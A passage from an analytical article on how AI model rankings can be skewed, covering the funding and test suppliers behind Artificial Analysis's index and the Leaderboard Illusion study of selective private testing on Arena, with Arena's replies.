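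Epoch AI, which publishes the rival index discussed earlier, is funded differently. It is a nonprofit, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of at least $70,000 with its date and amount. The largest recent one was $22.7 million from the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Donors can also have interests, but readers can at least see who the large donors are and how much they gave.

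### The companies behind the tests

Artificial Analysis depends on other companies for some of its tests. GDPval-AA uses tasks released by OpenAI, GDP.pdf comes from Surge AI, and AutomationBench-AA comes from Zapier. Together these made up 25% of version 4.3.

All three companies have a commercial interest in AI models. OpenAI's own models are in the ranking. Surge AI supplies human-made data to AI developers, including labs that the index ranks. Its customers could gain an advantage without anyone cheating, because training data written to Surge's standards might resemble Surge's test. Zapier sells software that automates office work and can connect to models from several labs. Its launch-day message about Astra's result was good publicity for both Zapier and OpenAI.

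These ties do not predict which lab a test will favour. Astra scored worse than Sol on GDPval-AA, the test built on OpenAI's data. Surge AI and Zapier also have reasons to stay on good terms with more than one lab.

Even without GDPval-AA, tests from companies with ties to the labs make up 25% of the index. One is FrontierCode 2.0, a private test from Cognition that Artificial Analysis added in version 5. Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent that can run on the labs' models. OpenAI's launch post for Astra, published seven weeks before Cognition's test was being used to rank the model, quotes Cognition praising Astra's "excellent computer use, writing, and codebase understanding" and saying that it was adding the model to Devin that day.

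Hill-Smith said in January that the company was comfortable with partnerships of this kind "with the right disclosure". The company names the maker of each of these tests, but its disclosure would be more useful if it also stated whether the maker sells to, buys from or promotes any lab in the ranking. This matters more as the private share of the index grows, because outsiders cannot inspect private questions.

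### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-studied example of a distorted AI ranking is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a site that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million contests on the site and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer that had models on the leaderboard and believed Arena was showing them too rarely. They disclosed this in the paper.

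The main finding of *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that Arena let some developers test many unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. The abstract of the later conference version does not name Meta, but adds that the developer with 27 versions released one that entered the leaderboard in second place.

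Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's ability even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some luck, and the highest one usually contains a lot of good luck. In the paper's notation, with N versions whose measured strengths are β̂₁ to β̂_N:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ]

The left side is the expected value of the highest score, and the right side is the expected value of any single score. If equally strong versions each have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20.

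The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. This is correct but does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can see both scores and publish the higher one gains four places by chance.

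Arena had a stronger reply on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported their simulation result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the size of the gain depended on the simulated spread of scores, which the researchers had chosen themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new users voted on the released model. It also argued that helping developers find their best version is good. That is fair when one version really is better, but the early score will still be too high.

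The study also found unequal access to data. Google's models had received an estimated 19.2% of all data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weights models shared 29.7%. Developers can learn from what users ask, and those who serve a model through their own API see every question it receives. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained models on different mixtures of data. The win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data in the mixture to 49.9% with 70%.

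Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions and that an AI model, not Arena's users, judges the answers. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena's questions helps on similar questions, but not how many places a developer would gain on the leaderboard.

The researchers also counted 205 models that Arena had effectively retired without notice, compared with 47 it officially listed as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open models. Arena estimates strength with the Bradley–Terry method, which can compare two models that were never matched against each other through opponents they share. If many models disappear, those links weaken and the ratings become less reliable.

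Arena denied giving big labs preferential treatment. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere. Its first public response had stressed that it published scores only for publicly released models. Willison found this response disappointing because it did not address the paper's point that a developer could still decide which version to release after seeing the scores.

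### What Arena changed

Arena has since clarified its rules, but it still allows the main practice that the researchers wanted it to stop. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* openly allows developers to test several versions before a release. Arena gives the developer the results privately and then removes the anonymous model. If the developer later releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to set a public limit on the number of versions, such as three at a time. The only limit mentioned in the policy is that testing is subject to the system's constraints.

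The current rules, which Arena (2026) last updated on 30 April, also set conditions for listing a model before its public release. The developer must give Arena access for at least 30 days and publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks of the score. If the developer withdraws access early, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until Arena can test the model again.

Arena also publishes its changes. An entry in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), addressed to "the community and our customers", explains that a new way of measuring command-line errors had moved many models on the leaderboard, and promises recalculated scores for older results. Arena began as a university project but is now a business, and SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reported that its value had tripled in seven months. Both Arena and Artificial Analysis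 therefore have to protect the integrity of their rankings while selling services to people with an interest in those rankings.

### What carries over to an index of fixed tests

Some of Arena's problems hardly affect the Intelligence Index. Every model answers the same questions, so a big lab does not get a better estimate by appearing in more contests. On most of the tests, removing an old model does not change the other models' scores. The exceptions are tests with Elo ratings, which made up 25% of version 4.3 and 15% of version 5. For those tests, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's score for the index.

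Luck also matters less. If the company's one-point margin of error is right, the best of ten equally good versions would score only about 0.8 points too high. That could break a tie like the one at 53, but it could not produce Fable 5.1's initial five-point lead.

The larger risk is that a lab picks the model version that scores best on the tests. Artificial Analysis offers labs private testing, and it does not appear to publish a limit on the number of versions a lab can test or a rule that the results must be released later. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic used the service in this way in September. A lab would not need the service for the public tests, which made up 55% of version 4.3 of the index, because it can run those itself as often as it likes.

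Private tests make this harder, but they do not keep the questions completely hidden. When Artificial Analysis tests a model through a lab's API, the questions pass through the lab's systems, just as Arena's do. The lab does not receive the answers or marking criteria and may not know which requests come from a tester, but it could still learn what kind of work the test contains.

Arena can correct a lucky early score by collecting votes on new questions from new users. Artificial Analysis cannot do the same by repeating a fixed test, because a model that was chosen or tuned to suit those questions will do well on them every time. It needs new tests, and Hill-Smith said in January that building them was the only remedy. But each new test also lets the company decide again what to measure and when to introduce the test, which is the power its critics objected to in September. Arena has less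 of this power because its users write most of the questions.
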